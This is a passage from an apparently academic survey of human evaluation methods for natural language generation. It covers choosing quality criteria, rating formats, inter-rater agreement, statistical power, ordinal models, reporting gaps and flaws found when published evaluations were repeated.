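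Its designers have also changed their minds about where some criteria belong. In 2020, they gave coherence as an example of a criterion for both form and content. QCET lists it under content, though the shorter 2025 account still describes it as a property of the output as a whole. They divided Pan's definition of fluency into three parts in one paper and two in another. If even the designers hesitate over such cases, other researchers will sometimes place the same criterion differently.

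QCET's list also has gaps. To cover the papers they analysed, Yang and colleagues had to add six criteria, including engagingness, empathy, creativity and the absence of toxic content. They counted 248 uses of engagingness and 409 of the absence of toxic content across human and automated judges. QCET draws on specialist papers up to 2019 and on 120 more recent ones, which may explain why it missed qualities that became important as chatbots spread. Its designers expected such gaps and made the tree easy to extend.

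### Different tasks need different criteria

Some criteria make sense only for certain tasks. Style transfer systems rewrite a text in a new style, for example by making a rude email polite. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (2021) examined 97 papers and found that researchers mainly evaluate whether the style has changed, whether the meaning has stayed the same, and whether the result is fluent.

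The three scores are useful only together. A system that returns the rude email unchanged would get full marks for meaning and, if the email was well written, for fluency. A system that replaces every email with "Thank you so much for your kind message" would do well on style and fluency but lose all the meaning. Each system fails on only one criterion, so an average could hide the failure.

Style transfer papers are unusually consistent in naming the same three qualities to assess. However, the review found that papers often leave out details of the evaluation procedure and that no standard procedure exists, so their results are still not comparable.

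Chatbot researchers agree less about criteria. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counted more than 27 criteria and found that few papers used exactly the same ones. Overall quality was the most common, used in 40 papers, while only one paper used adequacy. One surveyed paper defined "fluent" as grammatically correct, and another defined "readability" the same way.

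Part of this variety is reasonable. A chatbot that books flights needs to complete the booking, while one that keeps a lonely person company needs to be engaging and perhaps funny. Humour is an example of a feature, because the same joke could improve the second chatbot and spoil the first. Van der Lee and colleagues also mention PARRY, a 1970s chatbot that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. High scores for coherence and fluency would not have shown that the imitation was accurate.

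### Standard or tailored criteria?

Cases like PARRY suggest that researchers should choose criteria for each task. Van der Lee and colleagues agree, noting that weather reports need accuracy while style transfer needs a check that the style has changed. But they also say that without standard names for criteria, it is hard to compare results with earlier work. They cite other researchers' suggestion that each task should have shared guidelines.

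Researchers can choose different criteria for different tasks and still use the same name whenever they assess the same quality. Belz and colleagues show this with a 2024 system by Kamath and colleagues that writes short highlights of holiday accommodation for a booking website. Kamath and colleagues assessed the highlights for grammaticality, informativeness, clarity, consistency with the full description, and whether they added anything not in the description. All five criteria are on the standard list, although Kamath and colleagues used other names for some of them.

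Someone who understood the booking business had to decide which criteria on the list mattered. Belz and colleagues remark that humanlikeness would also have been a sensible way to assess the language. They add that a highlight such as "far from the city centre" would be true and grammatical but would not attract guests, and the evaluation had no separate criterion for how appealing a highlight was.

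A stronger objection is that evaluations using the same standard name may not measure the same thing. Belz and colleagues expect two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion, with the same systems, task and data, to agree on which system is better. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption behind QCET, not an experimental result. Two groups could both choose "clarity" from the list and then word their questions so differently that raters judge different things. If a paper gave the standard name without the question, readers would still have much the same difficulty knowing what the raters judged.

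Some researchers avoid choosing criteria by asking only about overall quality. But Hastie and Belz, cited by van der Lee and colleagues, argue that overall success is often too abstract to measure directly, and that researchers should measure separate criteria and weight them by importance. Weighting is also difficult, because more fluency may not make a text more useful once it is fluent enough to understand. Criteria can also conflict. For example, each fact added to a short report on a large amount of data makes it harder to read.

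### Can raters tell the criteria apart?

Using separate criteria is worth the effort only if raters distinguish between them, and they may not. Belz and colleagues point out that scores for criteria that seem very different, such as readability and similarity of meaning, often have correlations between 0.93 and 0.99, even when evaluations collected the scores separately to stop raters from mixing them up. Perhaps raters form one general impression of a text and repeat it for every question.

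But scores on two criteria can also correlate highly when raters distinguish the criteria perfectly well. Suppose we calculate the correlation from the average scores of ten systems. A system based on a better language model will probably write more readable sentences and also preserve more of the meaning, so it will score higher on both.

Texts that are good in one way and bad in another are a better test of whether raters can tell criteria apart. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study scored GPT-2's grammatical but wandering stories about two points lower for relevance than for grammar, while the crowd workers' scores differed by only half a point. Whether raters can separate criteria therefore depends partly on who they are and how they work.

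An older study of weather forecasts, which Belz and colleagues also cite, found that automatic metrics correlated strongly with human scores for fluency but not with those for the accuracy of the weather information. The raters therefore cannot simply have given each text the same score for both qualities.

Relevance is easy to distinguish from grammar, and fluency from accuracy. Fluency, readability and clarity are much closer in meaning, and no experiment described here shows that ordinary raters can distinguish them. If they cannot, asking about all three instead of one triples the number of judgements but adds little information.

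## How are judgements collected and analysed, and can they detect the differences reported?

Once researchers have chosen a quality such as clarity, they have to decide how raters will judge it, for example by scoring each text, answering a yes/no question or picking the better of two texts. This choice, the number of texts and the statistical analysis all affect what the results can show. In the invented evaluation of four summarisers, system D's lead over system C for informativeness (4.1 to 3.6) could be real or due to chance.

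### Scores, choices and rankings

Scoring texts one at a time was the most common method in the 478 evaluations from 2000 to 2019 that Howcroft and colleagues coded, appearing in 207 of them (43%). Raters compared or ranked outputs in 72 evaluations (15%), said how much they agreed with a statement about the text in 48, and sorted texts into categories in 38. Most of the rest measured how well people did a task or collected comments and corrections.

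Mei and colleagues found a more even mixture of formats in papers from 2024 and 2025. The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers used several formats.

| Format | Example of a question about a summary | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgement | Does the article support everything in the summary? | 26% |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two summaries is better? | 22% |
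| Likert scale | "The summary is clear." Do you strongly agree, agree, disagree...? | 22% |
| Numeric scale | How clear is the summary, from 1 to 10? | 21% |
| Categorisation | What kind of error does the summary contain? | 13% |
| Ranking | Put these four summaries in order, from best to worst. | 3% |

Binary answers are quick to give and easy to interpret, since "80% of the summaries had no errors" means the same to everyone. But they don't distinguish a summary with one wrong date from one that is wrong from start to finish. Sorting errors into categories shows what went wrong, but researchers must decide how serious each kind of error is before they can say which system is better.

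Comparisons can reveal small differences, because a rater may prefer one of two summaries that would both have scored 4 out of 5. However, if raters prefer one system's summaries for 60% of articles, that system might be slightly better on most of them or much better on a few. Scores show the size of a gap, but they depend on how strict each rater is, and they stop being useful when nearly every text gets full marks.

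Van der Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which rankings and continuous scales gave more consistent results than Likert scales. Those studies mostly asked one question per criterion, which may have put Likert scales at a disadvantage. In the original sense, a Likert scale is a set of related statements, and researchers add up each person's answers. To measure clarity, the statements might be "I understood every sentence", "I never had to reread" and "The main point was obvious".

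NLG researchers who use Likert scales seldom combine the answers to several statements. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from specialist conferences. Of the 37 that used Likert scales, only one did so, and the others analysed each statement separately. In 64 papers, the researchers either did not say which type of scale they had used or named it imprecisely. This imprecise reporting probably also blurs the distinction between Likert and numeric scales in Mei and colleagues' figures.

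Five-point scales are the most common. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven points, because older experiments found that fewer points made answers less reliable and more points brought no improvement. They also warn that the order of the texts can affect scores, because raters get tired and change their standards as they go. If everyone reads one system's summaries before another's, a difference in scores may come from the order. Four texts have 24 possible orders, which is too many for most experiments to cover, but showing the texts in random order is usually enough.

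### How far raters agree

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that comes about by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two raters say whether the article supports everything in each of five summaries.

| Summary | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No |

They disagree about one summary in five, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. For the expected disagreement, we pool all ten answers (seven "yes" and three "no") and calculate how often two drawn at random would differ. That is (7 × 3 + 3 × 7) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.47. Alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.47 = 0.57.

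Suppose instead that summary 5 had been accurate and both raters had said "yes". They would still agree on four of the five summaries. But with nine "yes" answers and one "no", the expected disagreement would equal the observed disagreement of 0.2, so alpha would drop to 0. When almost every text is good, raters can agree most of the time and still get a very low alpha. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend also reporting the simple percentage of agreement, which would be 80% in both cases.

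The right version of alpha depends on the type of answer. If one rater gives four summaries 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, they never give the same summary the same score. Alpha for unrelated categories is −0.12, which is worse than chance, but a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size gives 0.71, because the raters are always one point apart. For ordered ratings, *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends measures that account for the size of disagreements. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, observes that measuring agreement has become more complex as annotation has expanded from simple categories to subjective judgements and continuous ratings.

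Many papers do not report agreement between annotators, or measure it in an unsuitable way. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, found that only 24 of 135 NLG papers from 2008 to 2018 (18%) reported agreement, and 9 of those 24 used a measure that did not suit their data. Van der Lee and colleagues found that 12.5% of the 2018 papers with a human evaluation reported agreement, and Mei and colleagues found that 46% of papers from 2024 and 2025 did. Reporting agreement has probably become more common, although Mei and colleagues covered only long generated texts.

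Agreement values are usually low. Amidei and colleagues found an average of 0.62 in the five papers that used Krippendorff's alpha. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised discarding data below 0.67. Landis and Koch, in another popular guide, describe values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, so the same ratings could be judged worthless or rather good depending on which guide a researcher cites.

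### What does low agreement mean?

Raters may disagree because the instructions were vague, or because they understand the question but have different opinions. Mei and colleagues point out that a measure of agreement mixes these two causes. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) discusses research that treats disagreement as useful information about people's views, whereas earlier work treated it only as a problem to minimise.

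There is evidence for both causes. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used two sets of ratings of the same system outputs. The second group of raters received clearer definitions and more guidance, and agreed with each other more than the first group did. But in a pilot study by Amidei and colleagues, in which seven judges assessed ten questions about short passages, some disagreement remained however often the researchers revised the guidelines.

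In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018), the same team argued that people differ in how they judge language for reasons that no instructions can remove. They warned that researchers who push raters too hard to agree may end up rewarding text that is less like natural human language.

*Agreement is overrated* proposes measuring correlation as well as agreement, to see whether raters put texts in a similar order even if one is stricter. The paper tests the idea on 5,822 image descriptions that three experts had scored from 1 to 4. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, but the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second usually gave a higher score than the first, and the third a higher score than the second.

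The figure of 0.98 somewhat overstates agreement, because Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores any pair of texts that either rater scored equally. With only four possible scores, many pairs are tied. Still, separating differences in strictness from disagreement about which texts are better is useful for comparing systems. Differences in strictness cancel out when every rater judges every system, but disagreement about which texts are better remains and makes a real difference between systems harder to detect.

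About 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample explained how they dealt with disagreements between raters. Of these, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the answers and 17% had raters reach a consensus. A majority vote treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous decision. This is reasonable if the third rater made a mistake, but if a third of readers dislike a system's style, the published result won't show it.

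### Judging long texts in parts

Raters find it harder to agree on a single score for a long text. One rater may forgive two mistakes in a 200-word summary that another considers serious. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters agree more when they judge such summaries piece by piece.

One survey covered 162 papers, published from 2018 to 2022, that used datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. Only 44 had people evaluate the long summaries. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of those papers and judged smaller parts, such as sentences, in 6.

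The experiment covered 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and some by machines. In one condition, three raters gave each summary a single score for faithfulness, which is whether the source supports what the summary says. In the other, three raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the percentage of supported clauses. If a rater accepted 18 of 20 clauses, the summary's score was 90.

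On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters of the same summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the researchers stopped the systems from copying long runs of words from the article.

A smaller standard deviation may mean that raters agree more about which summaries are good, but it could also mean that clause-by-clause scores are all bunched near the top. Krishna and colleagues found another benefit that is harder to explain by bunching. When they correlated automatic metrics with the human scores for biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause-by-clause judgements and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. The clause-by-clause judgements gave a more precise result without changing the order of the systems.

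Judging every clause takes a lot of work. Krishna and colleagues estimated the effect of having each rater judge a random half of the clauses. The scores stayed close to those from judging all the clauses, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

Raters found deliberate errors with 92% accuracy when the source passages that seemed to match each clause were highlighted, and with 93% accuracy without highlights. Most raters said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

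This method suits faithfulness because each clause is either supported or not. Coherence depends on how clauses fit together, so raters could not judge it one clause at a time. Giving every clause the same weight is also questionable because, for example, a wrong dose in a summary of a drug trial matters more than a wrong publication date.

### How large a difference can 100 texts reveal?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

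Suppose people would prefer D's summary to C's for 60% of all news articles. The group picks 100 articles at random and asks a different person to choose the better summary of each, so the 100 choices are independent. It then tests whether two equally good systems could plausibly have produced the result. If the systems were equally good, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level would find a difference at most 5% of the time. For this test to find that D is better, people must choose D's summary for at least 61 of the 100 articles.

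Although D really is better, it will win on 61 or more articles in only 46% of such experiments. More than half the time, the group would fail to detect the difference. The number of articles needed for 80% power is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 194

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single choice when the true preference is 50% and 60%, and 0.1 is the difference between those two preferences. If people preferred D's summary for only 55% of articles, the group would need about 780, roughly four times as many, because the difference would be half as large.

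A result that is not significant therefore does not show that two systems are equally good. Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 25 articles, D needs 18 wins for a significant result, so any significant preference the group finds for D will be at least 72%, although the true preference is 60%. If researchers publish only their significant results, most published differences from small experiments will be too large.

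It might seem easier to have three people judge each of the 100 articles and count 300 judgements. But if D wrote an unusually good summary of one article, all three raters will probably prefer it, so their answers are not three independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between judgements of the same article is ρ, three judgements per article are worth about

300 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. That is 150 if ρ is 0.5, and only 100 if the raters always agree. In that extreme case, a test that treated the 300 judgements as independent would find a difference between two equally good systems about a quarter of the time. Judgements by one person are also related, because that person may have a taste for one system's style.

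Van der Lee and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the difference between systems while allowing for strict raters, difficult texts and raters who favour a particular system.

Comparing more systems raises the chance of a false finding. Comparing every pair among five systems takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true figure is somewhat lower because the pairs share systems, but testing three quality criteria would triple the number of tests.

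The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must be significant at the 0.5% level. D would then need 65 wins out of 100 against C, and the power would fall from 46% to 18%. Adding systems makes an evaluation more informative, but it also requires more texts to maintain the same power.

### The power of published evaluations

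Most papers do not include the tests that would reveal these problems. Van der Lee and colleagues found statistical tests in 33% of the human evaluations from 2018, and only 19% of the papers stated a hypothesis or research question. In Krishna and colleagues' survey, only 12 of the 44 papers included any statistical analysis, although most had evaluated fewer than 50 summaries.

Mei and colleagues found standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals in 9% of papers. They did not count significance tests. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to choose the number of texts.

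In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the statistical power of typical experiments. They took 117 comparisons from the 41 EMNLP papers in their survey and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In 57% of the experiments, three people rated each item.

Estimating power also requires knowing how much raters and texts vary, which papers rarely report. The team took these figures from several large datasets with many ratings per text. They then simulated experiments with a known difference between two systems and counted how often a statistical test detected it.

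With the variation found in most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave 80% power only if the difference was at least 0.2, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when raters and texts varied much less, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on the same scale) with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item. In the invented evaluation, which had three raters and only 40 articles, D's half-point lead would probably be too small to detect unless the raters were unusually consistent.

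Card and colleagues also looked for signs that small experiments were published only when they found large differences. Larger experiments did report slightly smaller differences, but this could be due to chance (tau = −0.07, p = 0.32). The simulations are better evidence of a problem because they show that the usual design has low power to detect small differences, though they cannot show which published findings are wrong.

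### Is the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 4 to 5?

Averaging ratings treats the steps between scores as equal. But ratings are ordinal, which means that a 5 is better than a 4, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between a 2 and a 1. In their review of rating scales, Amidei and colleagues found that 68 of 85 papers treated the steps as equal, and only 3 justified doing so.

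*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows mathematically that averaging ratings can reverse a rater's true preference between two systems. For example, a rater might give dangerous medical answers a 1, clumsy but safe ones a 2 and excellent ones a 5. If system X gets a 5 for half its answers and a 1 for the rest, while system Y always gets a 2, X has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the rater would much prefer to use Y.

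Howcroft and Rieser studied a different consequence, the loss of statistical power. They recommend an ordinal model, which assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and that cut-offs divide this scale into scores. The model estimates the cut-offs from the ratings, so they need not be evenly spaced. Suppose perceived quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and texts above 0.5 get the top score. A system with an average quality of 0 would get the top score 31% of the time, and one with an average of 0.25 would get it 40%.

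Howcroft and Rieser compared this model with one that assumes equal steps. Both were mixed-effects models, so they differed mainly in how they treated the steps. Using realistic settings estimated from six datasets of human ratings, Howcroft and Rieser simulated 100 experiments for each combination of ratings per text (3 or 10), texts per system (50, 100 or 500) and size of difference (four sizes).

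The ordinal model was more likely to detect a real difference in every setting, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the other model did with 100. The differences between systems in the real datasets were mostly small, with 9 out of 12 less than three quarters of a step. With 100 texts and three ratings each, reaching 80% power to detect a difference of three quarters of a step usually required the ordinal model.

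Howcroft and Rieser used ordinal models to create the simulated ratings, which favours the ordinal model to some extent, and real raters may not follow such models as closely. Amidei and colleagues cite earlier work which found that standard methods usually cope well with ordinal ratings, but also a 2018 study by Liddell and Kruschke which found that these methods can miss real differences, produce false ones and distort their size. Researchers have argued about this for nearly a century, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) again makes the case for ordinal models, in research on how people use computers.

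An ordinal model would not solve the problem of the dangerous medical answers. It estimates the cut-offs from how often raters use each score, which does not show how much worse they consider a 1 than a 2. Researchers would have to ask the raters directly, or report dangerous answers separately.

Better analysis can reduce the number of texts needed, but not enough to make very small differences detectable. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study of machine translation by Wei and Jia, which found that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take 10,000 judgements, even from perfect raters. As systems improve, their outputs differ less often and in subtler ways, so more judgements are needed. Wei and Jia suggest that when a human evaluation is too small to detect the difference in question, an automatic metric may be more reliable.

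## What do papers leave out, and could their evaluations be run again?

Readers can check an evaluation's size, raters and statistics only if the paper reports them. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper could report about a human evaluation and looked for them in the 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that they coded by hand. The median paper reported 7 of the 20. Only five reported more than 13, and none reported them all.

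### What authors report

Almost every paper named its quality criteria, and most gave the number of texts and raters. Far fewer gave details of how the researchers ran the evaluation.

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names of the quality criteria | 98% |
| Reasons for choosing them | 52% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Picture or code of the rating interface | 28% |
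| Steps to ensure good ratings, such as training | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of texts used to measure agreement | 17% |
| Ethics review | 11% |

Pay matters when repeating an experiment because it probably affects who accepts the task and how long they spend on it. An ethics review, usually by a university committee, checks that a study treats its participants properly. This is especially important when raters may have to read disturbing text, as they might have in the 26 papers on the safety of language models.

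These percentages overstate how fully the papers describe their evaluations, because the coders gave credit for any mention of an item. A paper that summarised its instructions in a sentence counted the same as one that reprinted them in full, so the 52% with guidelines includes some papers that don't give enough detail for anyone to follow the guidelines.

However, few studies need to report all 20 items. If raters settle their disagreements by discussion, a paper may not need an agreement figure, and authors who rate the texts themselves have no pay to report. Mei and colleagues' own survey needed no ethics review because they did the coding themselves and used only published papers.

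Some items on the list are also precautions that researchers may not have taken, such as a power analysis to choose the number of texts. No paper used one, so none could have scored more than 19. A low score can therefore mean that researchers skipped a step, not that they forgot to mention it. Mei and colleagues allow for this by expecting 15 or 16 items from most studies, but the median paper has fewer than half that many.

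Another large survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. It used a language model to extract details from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at ACL and related venues. It counted each job that people did in a paper as a separate task, which gave 2,667 tasks. Some were human evaluations, while in others people labelled data for a new dataset. Authors reported the number of items in 86% of tasks, but the raters' language proficiency in only 24% and their training in 19%.

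Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found information about recruitment in 90% of tasks, whereas Mei and colleagues found a recruitment platform in only 35% of papers. These figures measure different things, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues seem to have accepted a statement that the raters were students or the paper's own authors, while Mei and colleagues looked for a named source such as Prolific.

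Authors gave fewer details about recruitment, pay, training, quality control and other aspects of their raters and procedures when people evaluated a system than when they built a dataset. This may be because a dataset is the main product of its paper, while a human evaluation is often one table among several. Reporting on both kinds of work improved until about 2021 and has improved more slowly since. The figures probably overstate how fully the field as a whole reports these details, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers with words such as "human evaluation" or "manual annotation" in the title or abstract, and authors who mention this work there may describe it more carefully.

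### Guidelines and their faults

Guidelines are the instructions raters get on what to judge and how to use the scale. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched for these guidelines in papers from three major conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of 677 papers that mentioned human evaluation or manual assessment, 202 (30%) included guidelines.

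The true share of papers that release their guidelines may be higher than Ruan's figure, because some of the 677 papers may have mentioned human evaluation without doing one, and the team kept guidelines only from papers on NLG. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found released guidelines for 34% of tasks, close to Ruan's figure. Mei's 52% comes from later papers, and a description of the instructions was enough to count.

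Ruan and colleagues then had four trained students look for faults in the 227 sets of guidelines (some papers had more than one). Two students checked each set, and a third decided if they disagreed. To explain the kinds of fault, the researchers wrote an imaginary set of guidelines for ranking four summaries of film reviews.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Raters cannot tell whether to compare the summaries with the reviews or with a summary written by a person. |
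| Unclear rating | The guidelines list relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence but explain none of them. |
| Unconscious bias | Raters know that a person wrote the first summary and that machines wrote the rest. |
| Edge cases | There is no rule for two equally good summaries. |
| Prior knowledge | Raters must use specialist software without any explanation. |
| Inflexible instructions | Raters must score coherence one sentence at a time, although it depends on the whole text. |
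| Ethical issues | Nothing indicates whether the people who wrote the reviews agreed to this use of them. |

An eighth category covered anything else. The students found at least one fault in 77% of the guidelines, most often an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72.

One fault of any kind was enough to count towards the 77%, and Ruan and colleagues did not test whether better guidelines would have changed the scores, so the figure does not show that 77% of the evaluations went wrong. Some of the faults are debatable. In one real case, crowd workers chose the better of two captions for an image, and the guidelines told them that "a better caption is your subjective judgement". The students marked the guidelines as ambiguous and unclear. Leaving the choice to the raters was reasonable if the researchers wanted to know which captions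 people liked, but it was a fault if they wanted every rater to apply the same standard.

### An attempt to repeat published evaluations

Repeating an experiment takes much more information than understanding it. An experiment is repeatable if other people can run it again with the same design, using the same texts, questions and instructions, and the same kind of raters. Belz and colleagues looked for such experiments for a project in which about 20 laboratories would repeat them.

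Their search produced 177 papers. They dropped 61, mostly because these contained no new human evaluation. They searched the other 116, along with any supplementary files and online repositories, for the details needed to run the evaluations again, and found enough for about 5% of these papers.

The researchers then emailed each paper's authors to ask for the outputs that raters had seen, the form or screen on which raters had answered, the number and type of raters, and the total cost. If nobody replied, they sent up to two more emails, at least a week apart. When an address no longer worked, they looked for a newer one or tried another author. They found a working address for all but one of the papers, so lost contact details cannot explain the lack of replies for 71 papers.

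Authors replied about the remaining 45 papers. For 16, they could not send the outputs or the interface, and for another 8 the correspondence stalled. The team excluded one more paper because its experiment was too different from the rest. That left 20 papers with 28 experiments.

When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had moved on, usually from graduate school, and had not kept the files. Some researchers at companies could not share material for business reasons. Neither problem has much to do with how carefully the researchers worked. A student may run a sound experiment, then graduate and lose access to the university's computers.

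Even when authors were willing to help, the team had further questions about 26 of the 28 experiments and usually exchanged several rounds of emails about them. It settled every detail on its list for only 20 experiments, from 15 papers. Smaller questions remained, such as whether the researchers had shuffled the items. Sometimes the team learned by chance of an extra step it had not known to ask about.

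A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), uses these counts to estimate that about 5% of human evaluations are repeatable from public information, and up to about 20% with the authors' help. The second figure is generous, since 20 of the 115 remaining papers is 17%, and only 13% had every detail settled. The calculation also leaves out evaluations that the team had rejected as too expensive, too long or dependent on specialists such as doctors. Including these brings the total to roughly 130 papers with a human evaluation, and 20 of 130 is about 15%.

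Which 28 experiments were included depended on who replied, so Belz and colleagues then drew 20 papers at random from 631 suitable ones published at ACL, TACL and EMNLP, and examined their 26 experiments using only public information. They found both the outputs and the interface for one paper, or 5%, and one of the two for another three papers. This matches the first estimate, but with a sample of only 20 papers the true share could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%, so the 116 papers are better evidence.

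In the random sample, details about raters' instructions and training were the hardest to find. Belz and colleagues could tell whether raters had received proper instructions in only 3 of the 26 experiments, and whether they had received training in only 1. The dataset, task and criterion were clear in all 26, and the number and type of raters in about half.

The authors' replies suggest that when a paper does not mention training, there probably wasn't any. In the other set of 28 experiments, the team found out whether training took place in 24, and none had included it. Practice tasks were nearly as rare, at 1 in 24. When a paper does not mention instructions, it is harder to guess whether there were any, since 8 of the 23 experiments with a clear answer had provided them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues rightly warn that a missing detail does not prove that researchers skipped a step.

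### Errors behind the published results

Belz and colleagues chose six of the experiments to repeat and examined them closely. By May 2023, they had found problems in five of the six and were still finding more. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) later reported in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that all six experiments, which came from five papers, had at least one flaw.

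Some of the errors were in the published numbers. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they had used 50 inputs in each of two settings, but they had used 25. In another, a system's percentage in the text differed from the one in a figure. Belz and colleagues also mention mistakes that made systems look better or worse than they were.

Other errors were in code. In one experiment, raters marked factual errors in texts and a program counted them, but the program kept only the last error in each sentence. If a sentence about a basketball game gave the wrong score and the wrong day, the program recorded one error instead of two. This favours a system that makes several mistakes in one sentence over a system that spreads the same number across several.

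Another coding error was in a published script meant to prepare several systems' outputs for crowd workers. The script loaded one system's outputs twice and left out another's. The authors explained that they had introduced the mistake while tidying up the code after the experiment, so their results may be correct, but anyone who used the script to repeat the work would evaluate the wrong texts.

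In one experiment, the researchers also tried to shuffle the texts but did it wrongly, so the order may have affected the scores.

The design of the rating form can cause errors. In one experiment, raters had to score every sentence of a text and type the scores into a single box, separated by commas. Some typed two scores for a text with three sentences. Nobody could tell which sentence they had missed, so scores might be matched to the wrong sentences.

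Several research teams excluded raters or ratings without a fixed rule. One team gave only some raters attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't paying attention, and could not say exactly what the checks were. It stopped raters who failed from continuing but kept the work they had already done. In another experiment, the researchers gave priority to the ratings of the person they considered most experienced instead of averaging everyone's ratings. The published result therefore depends heavily on the opinion of one person they selected.

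Thomson and colleagues also describe a seventh experiment. Four raters judged each sentence, and the researchers then deleted any score that was more than one median absolute deviation from the median. If the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the median is 1, and the scores differ from it by 1, 0, 0 and 1. The median of those differences is 0.5, so the rule deletes the 0 and the 2 and leaves two raters in perfect agreement. The usual limit is three deviations, which would keep all four scores. The stricter rule made agreement look much better than it was, and Thomson and colleagues noticed only because they could not reproduce the published figures from the raw data.

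One flaw concerned ethics rather than results. A team had published the identification codes of its Mechanical Turk workers, which are not anonymous.

Reviewers could not have found most of these errors from the papers alone. Thomson and colleagues found them by rereading code, recalculating results and watching people use the rating form. They cite John Carlisle, who found flaws in 44% of trials submitted to a medical journal when he had each patient's data, but in only 2% when he did not. Published corrections are a poor guide to how common such errors are in NLP. From 2013 to 2022, the journal TACL published only one correction for a flaw in how researchers had run an experiment.

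### Are most evaluations flawed?

Six experiments are too few to estimate how common flaws are across the field. Even in a random sample, finding flaws in all six would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%. This sample was not random, because Belz and colleagues could choose only from experiments whose authors had replied, and they chose these six for a balanced mix of properties such as the number of raters and the difficulty of the task.

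That selection may make the problem look smaller than it is, because researchers who keep their files may also be more careful than average. Thomson and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect fewer flaws in experiments whose materials are unavailable. This seems right, but nobody can test it without those materials.

The count of six out of six does not measure how serious the flaws are, since it counts an error that distorts the scores the same as one that reveals workers' identities. Thomson and colleagues do not show how many of the flaws changed which system came out best. Readers cannot work this out themselves, because Thomson and colleagues withhold the names of the papers to protect the authors, two of whom did not want to be identified. The evidence suggests that errors are common and hard to see, but not that most published rankings are wrong.

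A laboratory that repeated a flawed experiment exactly would repeat the flaw, and one that corrected it would be running a different experiment. Belz and colleagues therefore changed the project. They decided to correct and standardise the experiments first, have two laboratories run each one, and compare the two new sets of results with each other.

### Do authors acknowledge these weaknesses?

The conferences ACL and EMNLP now require papers to include a section on their limitations. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, used a language model to classify 16,067 such sections from 2020 to 2025. By far the most common limitation, reported in 63% of papers, was narrow scope, such as covering only English or small models.

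Authors admitted problems with human judgement much less often. In 5.2% of papers, they mentioned that annotations or evaluations were subjective or inconsistent. In 6.0%, including some of the same papers, they acknowledged problems with measurement, such as an evaluation that was too small or lacked a fair comparison. Only 1.1% of papers mentioned that missing information or code would prevent others from reproducing the work.

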